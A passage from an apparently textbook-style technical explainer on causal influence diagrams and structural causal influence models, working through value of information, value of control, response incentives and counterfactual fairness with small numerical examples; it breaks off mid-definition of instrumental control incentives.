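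An earlier version of the framework used conditional probability tables. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a CID graph from a CID model, which adds a conditional probability distribution for every node except the decisions. A policy is also a set of conditional probabilities. The paper discusses the alternative, canonical form, and reports Dawid's objection to its deterministic functions. It didn't need such functions because it analysed only whether an agent could gain by observing or controlling a variable. Carey and colleagues added functions to the framework in 2020.

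The name "causal influence diagram" predates these papers. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), Heckerman and Shachter used it for an influence diagram that meets a weaker condition. The condition is that the decisions make no further difference to a variable once the values of its parents are fixed. If the coin isn't in the diagram, this condition requires an arrow from the bet to winning. But it places no causal restriction on arrows between variables that the decisions can't affect, such as age and interest in politics.

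| Paper | What a causal influence diagram is | What fills in the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Heckerman and Shachter, 1994 | An influence diagram in which decisions affect each variable only through its parents | Probability tables, with some deterministic nodes |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2019 | An influence diagram whose arrows are all causal | Probability tables |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | A graph whose edges reflect the causal structure of the environment | Functions and noise, in a separate model |

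The 2019 paper says that its diagrams automatically satisfy the rule that anything a decision affects must be one of its descendants. This is true if "affects" covers changes in individual cases. But the paper's models contain only tables. For the coin bet, a causal Bayesian network with no arrow between the bet and winning predicts every intervention correctly. With tables alone, a diagram can therefore be causal in the 2019 sense and still fail Heckerman and Shachter's test.

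### Two pairs of diagrams that behave alike

An appendix to the 2021 paper uses two pairs of diagrams to argue that incentive analysis needs the stronger condition, under which all the arrows are causal. The diagrams in each pair give the same joint distribution under every policy, and all four meet the weaker condition. The stories and numbers below are illustrative.

The first pair concerns a missing arrow. A shop decides whether to run an advertisement (D), which costs 1. The advertisement always brings in one customer (X), who spends 2, and no customer comes without it. The shop's payoff is U = 2X − D, so the true diagram has arrows from D to X, from X to U and from D to U.

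Since X always equals D, an analyst could write the payoff as U = D and leave out the arrow from X to U. The two diagrams give the same results under every policy for how often the shop advertises, how many customers come and what it earns. In both, the best decision is to advertise, for a payoff of 1. Both are in canonical form because everything downstream of the decision is deterministic.

They disagree about what would happen if someone changed X directly:

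| | Arrow from X to U | No arrow from X to U |
|---|---|---|
| Best payoff if the shop controls only D | 1 | 1 |
| Best payoff if the shop could also set X | 2 | 1 |
| Payoff if the shop advertises but someone turns the customer away | −1 | 1 |

In the true diagram, the shop would benefit from being able to set X, because it could get the customer without paying for the advertisement. X therefore has value of control. The shop also has an instrumental control incentive on X, because advertising earns money by bringing in the customer. The diagram without the arrow shows neither fact.

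In the second pair, one diagram has an arrow pointing the wrong way. It rains on half of all days, and the street is wet exactly when it has rained. Someone looks at the street and decides whether to wear boots. Their payoff is 2 for ordinary shoes on a dry street, 1 for boots on a wet street and 0 otherwise. The true diagram has an arrow from rain to the street, an information link from the street to the decision, and arrows from the street and the decision to the payoff.

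If the first arrow is reversed, the street is wet half the time and rain copies the street. The best policy is still to wear boots when the street is wet, with an expected payoff of 1.5. But in the true diagram, if someone made it rain on a dry day, the street would get wet and the person would put on boots, so there is a response incentive on rain. Stopping the rain would raise the expected payoff to 2, so rain also has value of control. In the reversed diagram, rain has neither, because it has no effect on anything.

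Heckerman and Shachter's partial answer is that if the shop could really bring in customers by other means, the modeller should add that option as a decision. The payoff would then vary with X even when the advertising stayed the same, so their condition would require the missing arrow. Adding a decision to make it rain would also rule out the reversed diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in 2021 that adding a decision for every variable makes the whole diagram causal. In the 2019 paper, they see an advantage in their own diagrams because an analyst can skip this step and ask about any variable straight away. The drawback is that nobody has to say what changing the variable would involve, which was the problem with the stolen money.

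The stronger condition seems better for analysing an AI system, because designers often want to know about variables that nobody had thought of controlling. But the appendix supports only half of the move from the 2019 framework to the 2021 one: its examples justify requiring causal arrows, but not replacing tables with functions. In both pairs, the diagrams make different predictions about interventions, and a causal Bayesian network with the correct arrows would get those predictions right.

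## Building a structural causal influence model

Adding functions and noise to a causal influence diagram gives a structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"). Everitt and colleagues define it as a combination of four things:

1. A causal influence diagram. Every variable has finitely many possible values, and the values of utility nodes are real numbers.
2. One noise variable for each node, including the decision and utility nodes, again with finitely many values.
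3. A structural function for each node except the decision, with the node's parents and its own noise as inputs.
4. A probability distribution over the noise, in which all the noise variables are mutually independent.

If a node isn't random, its noise variable can have a single value that never changes anything.

Apart from the missing function and the node labels, this is the definition of an SCM with independent errors. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, makes the link explicit by starting from an SCM. The modeller labels some variables as decisions and others as utilities, deletes the decisions' functions, and lists what the agent can observe before each decision. The functions and the list then determine the diagram, whereas the 2021 definition starts with the diagram. Carey adds that the "scoped SCM" of Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim is nearly equivalent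 and differs mainly by including a default policy.

Philip Dawid proposed a model of this kind in 2002 and called it a functional influence diagram. Everitt and colleagues credit it as an informal precursor but prefer the newer name because "SCM" is now more common than "functional model". However, Dawid remarks in *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024) that adding error variables to a Bayesian network gains nothing for purely probabilistic purposes.

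### Why the decision has noise but no function

The agent chooses the decision's function, called the policy, so the model leaves it unspecified. The policy takes the agent's observations and the decision's own noise as inputs and returns one of the available options.

Once we add a policy π, every node has a function and the SCIM becomes an SCM, written M_π. Interventions and counterfactuals then work as in any other SCM. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of all the utility nodes.

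The decision needs noise to be random, because a function always returns the same option for the same observations. Suppose ε^D is the roll of a ten-sided die. The platform can then show political posts to three users in ten by choosing a political post whenever the roll is at most 3. The agent chooses this rule but doesn't control the roll.

The noise also limits how finely the agent can randomise. With a fair coin and no observations, the share of political posts can only be zero, one half or one. Carey notes that a continuous noise variable would allow any share, but avoids using one because of the mathematical complications.

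With a single decision, restricting the agent to deterministic policies never lowers the maximum expected utility it can achieve. A randomised policy's expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of deterministic policies, so it can't be higher than the best of them.

Randomising matters more when there are several agents. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker decides whether to go to university, and an automated hiring system sees the worker's education but not whether they are hard-working or lazy. The game has several equilibria, which are combinations of policies where neither side could do better by changing its own policy alone. In one, lazy workers don't go to university and hard-working ones go with probability 1/2. The worker's policy needs noise to produce that probability.

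### The post example in full

The model has three nodes. The post, D, is the decision. The user's opinion, O, is a structure node. The utility, U, is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The arrows are D → O, D → U and O → U. The platform observes nothing about the user before it chooses the post.

Each node has its own noise variable, and each noise variable is a whole number from 1 to 10 with all values equally likely. The functions are:

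- **Post:** none, until the platform chooses a policy.
- **Opinion:** the threshold function from earlier, so O=1 when ε^O is at most 3 after an apolitical post, or at most 6 after a political one.
- **Clicks:** U=1 when ε^U is no higher than the threshold in the table below, and U=0 otherwise.

| Post | Opinion | Threshold for ε^U | Probability of a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | stays | 2 | 0.2 |
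| Apolitical | shifts | 5 | 0.5 |
| Political | stays | 3 | 0.3 |
| Political | shifts | 7 | 0.7 |

These click probabilities are illustrative and replace the ones in earlier examples.

Take a user with ε^O = 5 and ε^U = 6. After a political post, their opinion shifts and the threshold for clicking is 7, so they click. After an apolitical post, their opinion stays the same and the threshold is 2, so they don't.

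To find the best policy, we average over users:

- Always apolitical: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29 expected clicks
- Always political: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54 expected clicks

Each of the ten possible rolls of ε^D can lead to either post, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible policies. But expected clicks depend only on q, the share of rolls that lead to a political post, and equal 0.29 + 0.25q. Splitting the posts evenly would give 0.415, and the best policy is to show a political post whatever the roll.

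Part of the advantage comes from changing users' opinions, which is why designers might worry about an incentive to do so.

So far, the tables would have been enough, as Dawid's remark implies. We need the functions to work out whether a user who saw a political post and clicked would also have clicked on an apolitical one. Of the 100 equally likely combinations of ε^O and ε^U, 54 lead to a click after a political post. In 29 of those 54, the user would also have clicked after an apolitical post, so the probability that they would not have is 25/54, or about 0.46.

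That answer depends on the choice of threshold functions. Clicks have 16 response types, and the thresholds give a positive probability to only five of them:

| Value of ε^U | When the user clicks |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | always |
| 3 | always, except after an apolitical post that leaves their opinion the same |
| 4 or 5 | whenever their opinion shifts |
| 6 or 7 | only if the post is political and their opinion shifts |
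| 8, 9 or 10 | never |

If we instead treated every row of both tables as an independent draw, the click on the political post would give no information about the reaction to an apolitical one. The probability of no click on the apolitical post would be 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. The expected clicks would still be 0.29 for the apolitical post and 0.54 for the political one, so the political post would still be best.

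### From a SCIM to the other models

Two operations connect the SCIM to models from earlier sections. We can fix a policy, and we can sum over the noise.

| | Functions and noise | Probability tables |
|---|---|---|
| No policy yet | SCIM | Causal influence diagram with tables |
| Policy fixed | SCM | Causal Bayesian network |

We can fix the policy and sum over the noise in either order and get the same result. Suppose the platform shows a political post when ε^D is at most 3. If we fix this policy first, we get an SCM, and summing over its noise gives a causal Bayesian network in which the post is political with probability 0.3. If we sum over the noise first, opinion and clicks get their usual tables. The decision gets no table, and its noise drops out because no function uses it. We then add the policy as a table that gives a political post probability 0.3, and we get the same network.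 The platform expects 0.365 clicks per user in both cases.

Converting a policy from a table back to a function requires a choice about how to randomise. Suppose the platform knows which users are interested in politics, and shows political posts to half of the interested users and half of the uninterested ones. For each user, it could toss one coin and apply the result whether or not the user is interested. Or it could toss two coins, one to use if the user is interested and one to use if not. Suppose an uninterested user saw a political post. If they had been interested, they would certainly have seen one under the first method, but only with probability 1/2 under the second.

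In the SCIM of Everitt and colleagues, a policy is a function, so choosing a policy determines the decision's function. Hammond and colleagues instead let agents choose conditional probability tables, and so need a convention for turning these into functions. They considered letting each agent choose its noise distribution as well as its function, but rejected this partly because interventions could then affect noise variables, which SCMs rule out.

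Their convention is to make a separate, independent draw for each combination of policy and observation, as in the platform with two coins. They propose it for cases where nobody knows how the agent randomises, and acknowledge that other constructions would also reproduce the tables. An analyst who can read the platform's code should follow the code instead, as with the simulated users.

Hammond and colleagues also place these models in a grid of nine, according to the kind of question they can answer and the number of agents:

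| Kind of question | No agents | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Bayesian network | Influence diagram | Multi-agent influence diagram |
| Interventional | Causal Bayesian network | Causal influence diagram | Causal game |
| Counterfactual | SCM | SCIM | Structural causal game |

Causal influence diagrams in this grid have probability tables, as in the 2019 framework.

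Moving right across a row adds decisions and utilities. A multi-agent model includes the single-agent model as a special case, and a model with no decisions left to make is an ordinary Bayesian network or SCM. Moving down a column adds assumptions. Under the definition in which noise variables are nodes, every structural causal game is a causal game, and every causal game is a multi-agent influence diagram, so results about the models in the top row also hold for those in the rows below.

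However, the top row isn't purely observational, because an influence diagram makes causal predictions about what will happen under each policy the agent might choose. Hammond and colleagues therefore say that multi-agent influence diagrams technically lie between the first two rows.

### Holtman's notation for random functions

Holtman writes a function above each node in a diagram and puts square brackets around the random ones. A plain f means the node's value is always f of its parents' values. A bracketed [F] means F gives the probability of each value, so [F] is a conditional probability table written as a function. In the post example, opinion and clicks would both have bracketed functions, and the one for opinion would return 0.6 for a shift after a political post. This notation keeps the randomness inside the nodes and uses no noise variables.

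Every decision node has the same function above it, called π\*. Holtman defines it in two steps:

1. Redraw the decision nodes as ordinary nodes and replace π\* with a trial function, π′.
2. Let π\* be the trial function that gives the highest expected utility. If several tie, the rule always picks the same one.

The platform compares 0.29 with 0.54 and chooses the political post. Since π\* is a deterministic function, the decision needs no noise.

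Holtman presents the notation as an extension of the 2021 definitions that adds repeated actions and a discount on later payoffs. But a diagram with bracketed functions like these belongs with the causal influence diagrams in the grid, one row above the SCIM. It gives the right expected number of clicks, but we can't use it to work out whether the user who clicked on a political post would have clicked on an apolitical one.

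A modeller who needs that answer can keep the same notation by drawing the noise variables as nodes and making opinion and clicks deterministic functions. Holtman's dice game already has this form, because the dice are random and the score is a sum. Holtman mainly aims to specify how an agent should compute its policy, and expected utilities are enough for that.

### Common errors

The most tempting mistake is to treat the decision's noise as information about the world. Requiring the error terms to be independent rules this out. Take the earlier platform that gains 2 from showing a political post and loses 10 if the user's opinion shifts. Without any information about users, its best expected payoff was −3. Suppose a modeller uses the same number for ε^D and ε^O. The platform could then show an apolitical post when the number is 4, 5 or 6, and a political post otherwise. It would never cause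 a shift that the other post would have avoided, and its expected payoff would rise to −1.6. The platform would be acting as if it knew each user's response type, even though the diagram has no arrow from users to the decision.

Sharing noise between two other nodes also gives wrong answers. If opinion and clicks in the full post example both used the same roll, expected clicks would be 0.3 and 0.6 instead of 0.29 and 0.54, because everyone whose opinion shifted would click and nobody else would.

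Carey points out that the agent often can't observe structure nodes when it makes its decision, even though they are part of the model. The platform in the post example can't base its choice on whether the opinion shifts, because the shift happens afterwards and an arrow from the shift back to the decision would create a cycle.

A final check is to sum over the noise and confirm that the functions reproduce the intended tables. Carey presents two SCMs of a sprinkler and a lawn that are meant to give the same probabilities under every intervention. In the first, turning on the sprinkler gives a healthy lawn with probability 0.9. In the second, the lawn has probability 0.05 of being healthy regardless of the sprinkler, 0.9 of being healthy only if the sprinkler is on, and 0.05 of being unhealthy regardless. Turning on the sprinkler therefore gives a healthy lawn with probability 0.95 rather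 than 0.9. Changing the three probabilities to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 would fix the example.

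## Value of information and value of control: incentives that tables settle

In the full post example, the political post was best whichever functions we chose for opinion and clicks, as long as they fitted the tables. Two of the four incentive concepts that Everitt and colleagues study in their 2021 paper also depend only on the tables. A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding, and value of control if the agent could do better by setting it.

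### What the agent would gain

Suppose a user is type 0 or type 1 with equal probability, and a sensor reports the type correctly 80% of the time. The agent sees the reading, guesses the type, and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The diagram has arrows from the type to the reading and to the payoff, an information link from the reading to the guess, and an arrow from the guess to the payoff.

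| What the agent can do | Best policy | Best expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Guess without the sensor | Always make the same guess | 0.5 |
| See the reading | Guess what the sensor reports | 0.8 |
| See the type | Guess the type it sees | 1 |
| Set the type | Set it to 1 and guess 1 | 1 |

An observation is material if removing its information link lowers the best attainable expected utility. The reading is material because without it the agent's best expected utility falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

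Value of information extends this idea to variables that the agent doesn't observe. We add a link from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already, and check whether the variable is material in the new model. The type has value of information because seeing it would raise the agent's best result from 0.8 to 1. The definition doesn't cover descendants of the decision, since a link from one of them back to the decision would create a cycle.

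The 2021 paper covers only whether there is a gain. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) measures its size as the best expected utility with the link minus the best without it. The gain is 0.3 for the reading, and 0.2 for the type if the agent already has the sensor.

For value of control, the agent chooses a new structural function for a variable X as well as its own policy. The new function, g^X, can use the same inputs as the old one, namely X's parents and X's own noise. X has positive value of control if

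max over π of E_π[U] < max over π and g^X of E_π[U with g^X in place of X's function]

The type has value of control because setting it raises the best result from 0.8 to 1. The reading also has value of control, but only because the definition allows functions as well as constants. The agent could replace the sensor's function with one that always reports the truth, whereas a constant reading would make the sensor useless and return the agent to 0.5.

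In the post example, the user's opinion descends from the decision, so value of information doesn't apply to it. But it has value of control, because if the platform could make every user's opinion shift, political posts would get 0.7 expected clicks instead of 0.54.

### Writing the sensor as a table and as a function

As a table, the sensor looks like this:

| User's type | Sensor reads 0 | Sensor reads 1 |
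|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An agent that trusts the sensor earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.

To write the sensor as a function, let ε^S be a whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely. At least two functions fit the table:

| Value of ε^S | Sensor that flips | Sensor that sticks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | correct | correct |
| 7 or 8 | correct | reads 0 |
| 9 or 10 | wrong | reads 1 |

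Together with the coin flip for the type, this gives 20 equally likely noise settings. With either function, an agent that trusts the sensor guesses right in 16 of them, a probability of 0.8. An agent that always guesses 1 is right in 10, a probability of 0.5. An agent that sees or sets the type is right in all 20.

The two functions imply different counterfactuals. Suppose the sensor has misread a user. Under the first function, it would also have been wrong if the user had been the other type, but under the second it would have been right. The agent doesn't need to know which function is the true one to make its guess.

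The same reasoning works for any single-decision model. A policy's expected utility is a probability-weighted sum of utilities over all combinations of values, and the probability of each combination is the product of the tables' entries and the policy's probability for the decision. Adding an information link only gives the policy another input, and replacing a variable's function only changes that variable's table.

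The definition of value of control allows the new function to use X's noise. But with independent errors, that noise carries no information about anything else in the model, so the function can use it only to randomise X. Randomising can't beat the best deterministic function, for the same reason that it can't beat the best deterministic policy. This argument fails when noise is shared, as in the earlier example where the post and the opinion used the same number.

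The table-based 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues already gave graphical tests for both concepts, under the names "observation incentive" and "intervention incentive".

An analyst can work out value of information even if the arrows between chance variables aren't causal, for the same reason that reversing the arrow between age and interest in politics left the best posts unchanged. Value of control does require causal arrows, as the shop and rain examples showed, so the analyst needs to know the effects of interventions, but not any counterfactuals.

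### Finding useful observations from the graph

Sometimes a designer knows the graph but not the numbers. The graph can still rule out value of information for some variables.

An observation is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision, and requisite otherwise. A graph admits value of information for a variable if and only if the variable is requisite once we add a link from it to the decision (Theorem 9 of the 2021 paper). "Admits" means that the variable has value of information in at least one model with that graph. A sensor that is right only half the time has no value of information, even though its model has the same graph as ours.

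The paper applies the test to a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. The paper assumes that race affects which school a student attends, that the school affects the quality of their education, and that education affects their university grade. Gender has no effect on any of these. The graph is:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
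- high school → predicted grade ← gender
- predicted grade → accuracy

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility.

| Variable | Connection to accuracy, given the prediction and the other observations | Could it be worth observing? |
|---|---|---|
| High school | Open, through education and grade | Yes |
| Gender | Blocked, because its only path runs through the prediction | No |
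| Education | Open, through grade | Yes |
| Race | Blocked, because the model already sees the high school | No |

If the university hid the high school from the model, race could become worth observing. So a variable's value of information depends on what else the agent can observe, and it doesn't determine whether the predictions are fair.

### Soundness and completeness

A graphical test is sound if it never rules out something that could happen, and complete if it rules out everything that can be ruled out from the graph alone.

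Soundness follows fairly directly from d-separation. Given the decision and the other observations, a nonrequisite observation provides no further information about any utility the agent can affect, so the agent can ignore it without losing expected utility.

Completeness is harder to prove. If a variable isn't d-separated from utility, then utility depends on the variable in at least one model with that graph. But observing the variable may not help the agent. For example, suppose X is a coin flip, the decision D is 0 or 1, and the payoff is X + D. The payoff depends on X, but the best decision is always D = 1. According to Everitt and colleagues, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen overlooked this gap in a proof they attempted in 1999.

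Their proof constructs a model in which the agent needs the observation. In the simplest case, X is a coin flip, and the agent gets more utility when its decision matches the result.

The construction also works when the path to utility contains a collider. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, A and B, and the agent earns 1 for naming B correctly. The agent sees a light that shows whether the coins match. It can't infer B from the light alone or from A alone, but it can from both, so seeing A as well as the light raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 1. The proof extends this method to paths with any number of colliders.

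### The minimal reduction and value of control

Removing the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. In the grade example, this removes only the link from gender.

It isn't obvious that we can safely remove all these links at once, because the agent might be able to lose either of two observations but not both. Suppose the agent sees the sensor's reading on two identical screens. Neither screen is material, because the other is enough, but if we remove both, the agent's best result falls to 0.5.

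The minimal reduction avoids this problem by keeping both links. Each screen connects to the type through the underlying reading, which the agent sees only via the screens, so both screens count as requisite in the graph. Everitt and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that uses only the observations that remain in the minimal reduction.

A graph admits value of control for a variable other than the decision if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from that variable to a utility node (Theorem 16).

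Gender shows why the reduction is necessary. In the original diagram, gender has a directed path to accuracy through the prediction. The older requirement, from Ross Shachter's work in the 1980s, was only that a variable be an ancestor of utility, which wouldn't rule gender out. The minimal reduction breaks the path, so gender can't have value of control, though all the other non-decision variables can. For instance, if the model could give every student the same grade, its predictions would be perfectly accurate.

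The soundness proof uses the fact that, whatever new function the agent chooses for X, some optimal policy ignores the nonrequisite observations. If removing the links from those observations to the decision leaves no directed path from X to utility, changing X can't raise the best attainable utility.

The completeness proof covers two kinds of path. If the path avoids the decision, the agent can gain by changing the payoff directly, as with the user's type. If the path runs through the decision, the agent can gain by improving its information, as with the sensor.

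Neither graphical test measures how large the gain is, and the test for value of control also doesn't check whether the agent can influence the variable. In the 2021 paper's larger diagram of a recommendation system, users' original opinions admit value of control even though no post can change them. This makes value of control a rather imprecise test for a designer worried about manipulation.

### Calculating the values in software

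The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* is an open-source Python library for building and analysing these models. An analyst lists the nodes and arrows, marks the decisions and utilities, and gives each decision a list of options. Every other node gets a conditional probability distribution, which the analyst can write as a function of the node's parents. The library can then find optimal policies, calculate the effects of interventions and apply the graphical tests for incentives.

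The documentation's basic example is close to the sensor example. A variable S is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the agent sees S and chooses −1 or 1, and the payoff is the product of the two. The best expected payoff is 1 with the information link and 0 without it, so S has a value of information of 1. The graph also admits value of control for S, but S has none in this model because the agent already earns the maximum.

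An analyst can use the library to calculate a variable's value of information by solving the model with and without the link from that variable to the decision, then taking the difference in best expected utility. For value of control, the analyst can turn the variable into a second decision with the same parents and compare the best expected utility before and after the change.

Hammond and colleagues say that the library handles influence diagrams at the observational and interventional levels. That is enough to compute the value of information and the value of control, but not counterfactuals. The library may need some upkeep, since ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed its last code update as September 2023 when checked in August 2025.

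### Several decisions

The theorems above cover a single decision. With several decisions, removing one useless link can make another link useless. Suppose an assistant sees the sensor's reading and writes a report for a manager, who sees both the report and the reading and then guesses the type. The report adds nothing to the reading, so we can remove the link from the report to the manager. The assistant then has no influence on the payoff, so we can also remove the link from the reading to the assistant.

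Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that repeating this process gives a complete test for the value of observing chance variables, provided the diagram is soluble. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the agent can work out the best rule for each one without knowing the rules for earlier ones. This always holds if the agent remembers all its past decisions and observations. Like the 2019 paper, the proof uses probability tables without noise variables.

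The proof has to handle cases where a later decision can make up for information missing at an earlier one. If the payoff depends only on whether the final choice matches a coin, and the agent can see the coin at the later decision, it doesn't need to see the coin at the earlier one. The proof therefore adds a second task. The earlier choice determines which of two hidden bits the agent sees at the later decision, where it is rewarded for reporting that bit and its position. The reported position reveals the earlier choice, so the payoff can also depend on whether that choice matched the coin.

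The theorem doesn't cover the value of remembering a past decision. The graph can make such a memory look useful when it isn't, because an agent that fixes its first choice in advance doesn't need to observe it later.

Remembering a decision can be valuable in other diagrams. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which the agent sees a coin when making the first decision, but sees only that decision when making the second. The payoff is 1 if the second decision matches the coin. Seeing the first decision raises the best expected payoff from 0.5 to 1. This diagram isn't soluble, because the best rule for the second decision depends on how the first one encodes the coin.

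Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim had already proposed a test that applies to such diagrams. Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions is necessary for a wide class of graphs, but leave open whether the whole test is complete. They use structural causal models but note that their results apply equally to Bayesian networks and influence diagrams.

*What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) uses decision trees to study forgetful agents, including agents that can face the same choice more than once and can't tell the occasions apart. It measures value of information as a ratio instead of a difference. In its example, perfect information has a value of 2 for a buyer who wants to accept a good car and decline a bad one. The ratio is also 2 in the sensor example, where seeing the type raises the best expected utility of an agent with no sensor from 0.5 to 1.

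## Response and instrumental control incentives: where the noise matters

Value of information and value of control concern abilities the agent may not have. As Carey and colleagues point out, a chess program would gain from making its opponent resign at once, though it cannot, and a pilot would gain from knowing the altitude even if the altimeter were broken beyond repair.

The other two concepts in the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues concern the agent as it is. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy makes the decision depend on it. It has an instrumental control incentive if the agent's decision affects utility through it. Both definitions compare what happens with what would have happened under the same noise, so two models with identical probability tables can have different incentives.

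### Response incentives

A policy responds to a variable X if there is a value x and a noise setting ε for which

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

Here D(ε) is the policy's decision when the noise is ε, and D_x(ε) is its potential response under do(X=x). X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to X. The definition requires this of every optimal policy because an agent indifferent between two options could let its choice depend on anything without having a reason to.

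The agent doesn't have to observe X directly. In the earlier example, the person looked only at the street, but making it rain would still change whether they put on boots.

The graphical test uses the minimal reduction, which is the diagram without the information links that the agent can safely ignore. A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision (Theorem 12). The grade example admits a response incentive on race but not on gender, because only race has a directed path to the decision in the minimal reduction, through high school.

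To prove soundness, suppose the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision. As the previous section reported, some optimal policy uses only the observations that remain in the reduction. Under that policy, changing X can't affect the decision, so D_x(ε) = D(ε) for every x and every ε. Because at least one optimal policy doesn't respond to X, there is no response incentive on X.

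To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct a model with a response incentive for every graph that has such a path. In a simple case, S is −1 or 1 with equal probability, X is always 1, the agent observes W = X × S, and the payoff is D × S. The agent earns 1 by copying W. Setting X to 0 makes W always 0, so W contains no information about S and the average payoff is 0 under any policy. The average was 1 before, so the intervention must have changed some decisions.

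A variable can have value of information without admitting a response incentive, and vice versa. As the previous section showed, race can have value of information only if the university hides applicants' high schools from the model, but it admits a response incentive only if the model can see the school.

Designers will want some response incentives and not others. For instance, an AI system should respond to its shutdown button, but a university may not want its predictions to respond to race.

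### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition of fairness in 2017 that matches this second concern. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if

P(D_a′ = d | pa, a) = P(D = d | pa, a)

for every decision d, every alternative value a′, and every combination of observations pa and attribute a that has positive probability. The left-hand side is a counterfactual, which we calculate with Pearl's three steps.

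To illustrate this with grades, suppose the applicants come from two racial groups of equal size, A and B, and attend one of two schools, North and South. North takes 70% of group A and 40% of group B. At university, 80% of North's students and 30% of South's get a high grade. The most accurate policy is to predict a high grade for North and a low one for South.

An applicant from group A who attended North is certain to receive a high prediction. Only 40% of applicants would attend North if they were in group B, compared with 70% if they were in group A. The probability that this applicant would still have attended North if they had belonged to group B is therefore at most 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. Their prediction would then be high with probability at most 4/7 instead of 1, so the policy is counterfactually unfair.

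Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive (Theorem 14). Without a response incentive, there is an optimal policy under which changing the attribute never changes the decision, so that policy is counterfactually fair.

A fair policy can still respond to race. Suppose that high and low predictions were equally accurate for every applicant. The system could toss a coin for each applicant and predict a high grade on heads for those from North and on tails for those from South. With the same toss, changing an applicant's school would reverse the prediction, but the probability of a high prediction would be 1/2 either way, so the policy would be fair.

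The proof deals with such cases by replacing the fair policy with one that doesn't randomise. Fairness implies that changing the attribute doesn't change the set of possible decisions. The new policy always takes the first decision in that set, in some fixed order. It therefore never responds to the attribute, and it is still optimal because the old policy was optimal and sometimes made each of those decisions.

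The theorem helps separate unfairness that could happen from unfairness that the objective rewards. Kusner and colleagues showed that a decision can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if that attribute is one of the decision's ancestors. Race and gender are both ancestors of the predicted grade. But a system can be optimal without using gender, so only race can have a response incentive.

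Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the system's access to applicants' high school, which would make its predictions less accurate. With the numbers above, predictions based on the school are right 75.5% of the time. Without it, the system could do no better than predict a high grade for everyone, which would be right 57.5% of the time.

It is also debatable whether every effect of a sensitive attribute is unfair. Carey describes Silvia Chiappa's discussion of admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they more often applied to departments with low admission rates. Chiappa argues that this effect wasn't unfair on the college's part. A test of fairness should, in her view, cover only the other routes from gender to admission, but a response incentive doesn't distinguish between routes.

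### Equal tables, different response incentives

In the example of the two schools, the tables were enough to establish a response incentive. They aren't always. Consider a model with the graph X → O → D and with arrows from O and D to the utility. X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent observes O and earns 1 if its decision matches O. Here are two possible functions for O, where ε^O is a fair coin, 0 or 1:

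- **Coin version:** O = ε^O.
- **Flip version:** O = X XOR ε^O. XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. So O equals the coin if X = 0 and the opposite of the coin if X = 1.

In both versions, O is 1 with probability 0.5 whatever the value of X, so the two tables for O are the same. The other tables are the same too. Every policy and intervention therefore has the same effect in both models.

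The agent's best policy in both is to copy O, which always earns 1:

| X | ε^O | Decision in the coin version | Decision in the flip version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To find out whether the agent responds to X, we hold the coin fixed and change X. The decision stays the same in the coin version but changes every time in the flip version. Only the flip version has a response incentive on X, so an analyst cannot tell from the tables whether there is one.

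The graph doesn't settle the question either. In both versions, it has a directed path from X to the decision through an observation that the agent needs, so a response incentive is possible. An analyst who deleted the arrow from X to O because the rows are equal would wrongly rule out a response incentive in the flip version.

If X is race and O is school, the example describes two cohorts of applicants in which half of each racial group attends each school. Race does not affect which school anyone attends in the coin version, whereas in the flip version every applicant would have attended the other school if their race had been different. A system that bases its predictions on school treats the two groups identically on average in both cohorts, but it is counterfactually fair only in the coin version.

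The share of applicants whose school depends on their race could be anything from 0 to 100%, and a response incentive exists unless that share is exactly zero. An analyst who treated the potential outcomes as independent, as Beckers does for models that include every relevant cause, would get a share of one half and so would always find a response incentive.

If different settings of X change the probability of some decision under every optimal policy, then X must have a response incentive, because a probability can't change unless some individual decisions do. In this model, that happens whenever the two rows of O's table differ. The existence of a response incentive is therefore in doubt only when the rows are identical, which should be rare in practice.

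Much more often, the doubt is about how many people it affects. With the 70% and 40% attendance rates, the share of applicants whose prediction would change if their race were different could be anything from 30% to 90%.

### Instrumental control incentives

The second concept uses a nested counterfactual, written U_{X_d}. To calculate it for a noise setting ε:

1. Find the value that X would take if the decision were d.
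2. Go back to the agent's actual decision, set X to that value, and recompute the utility.

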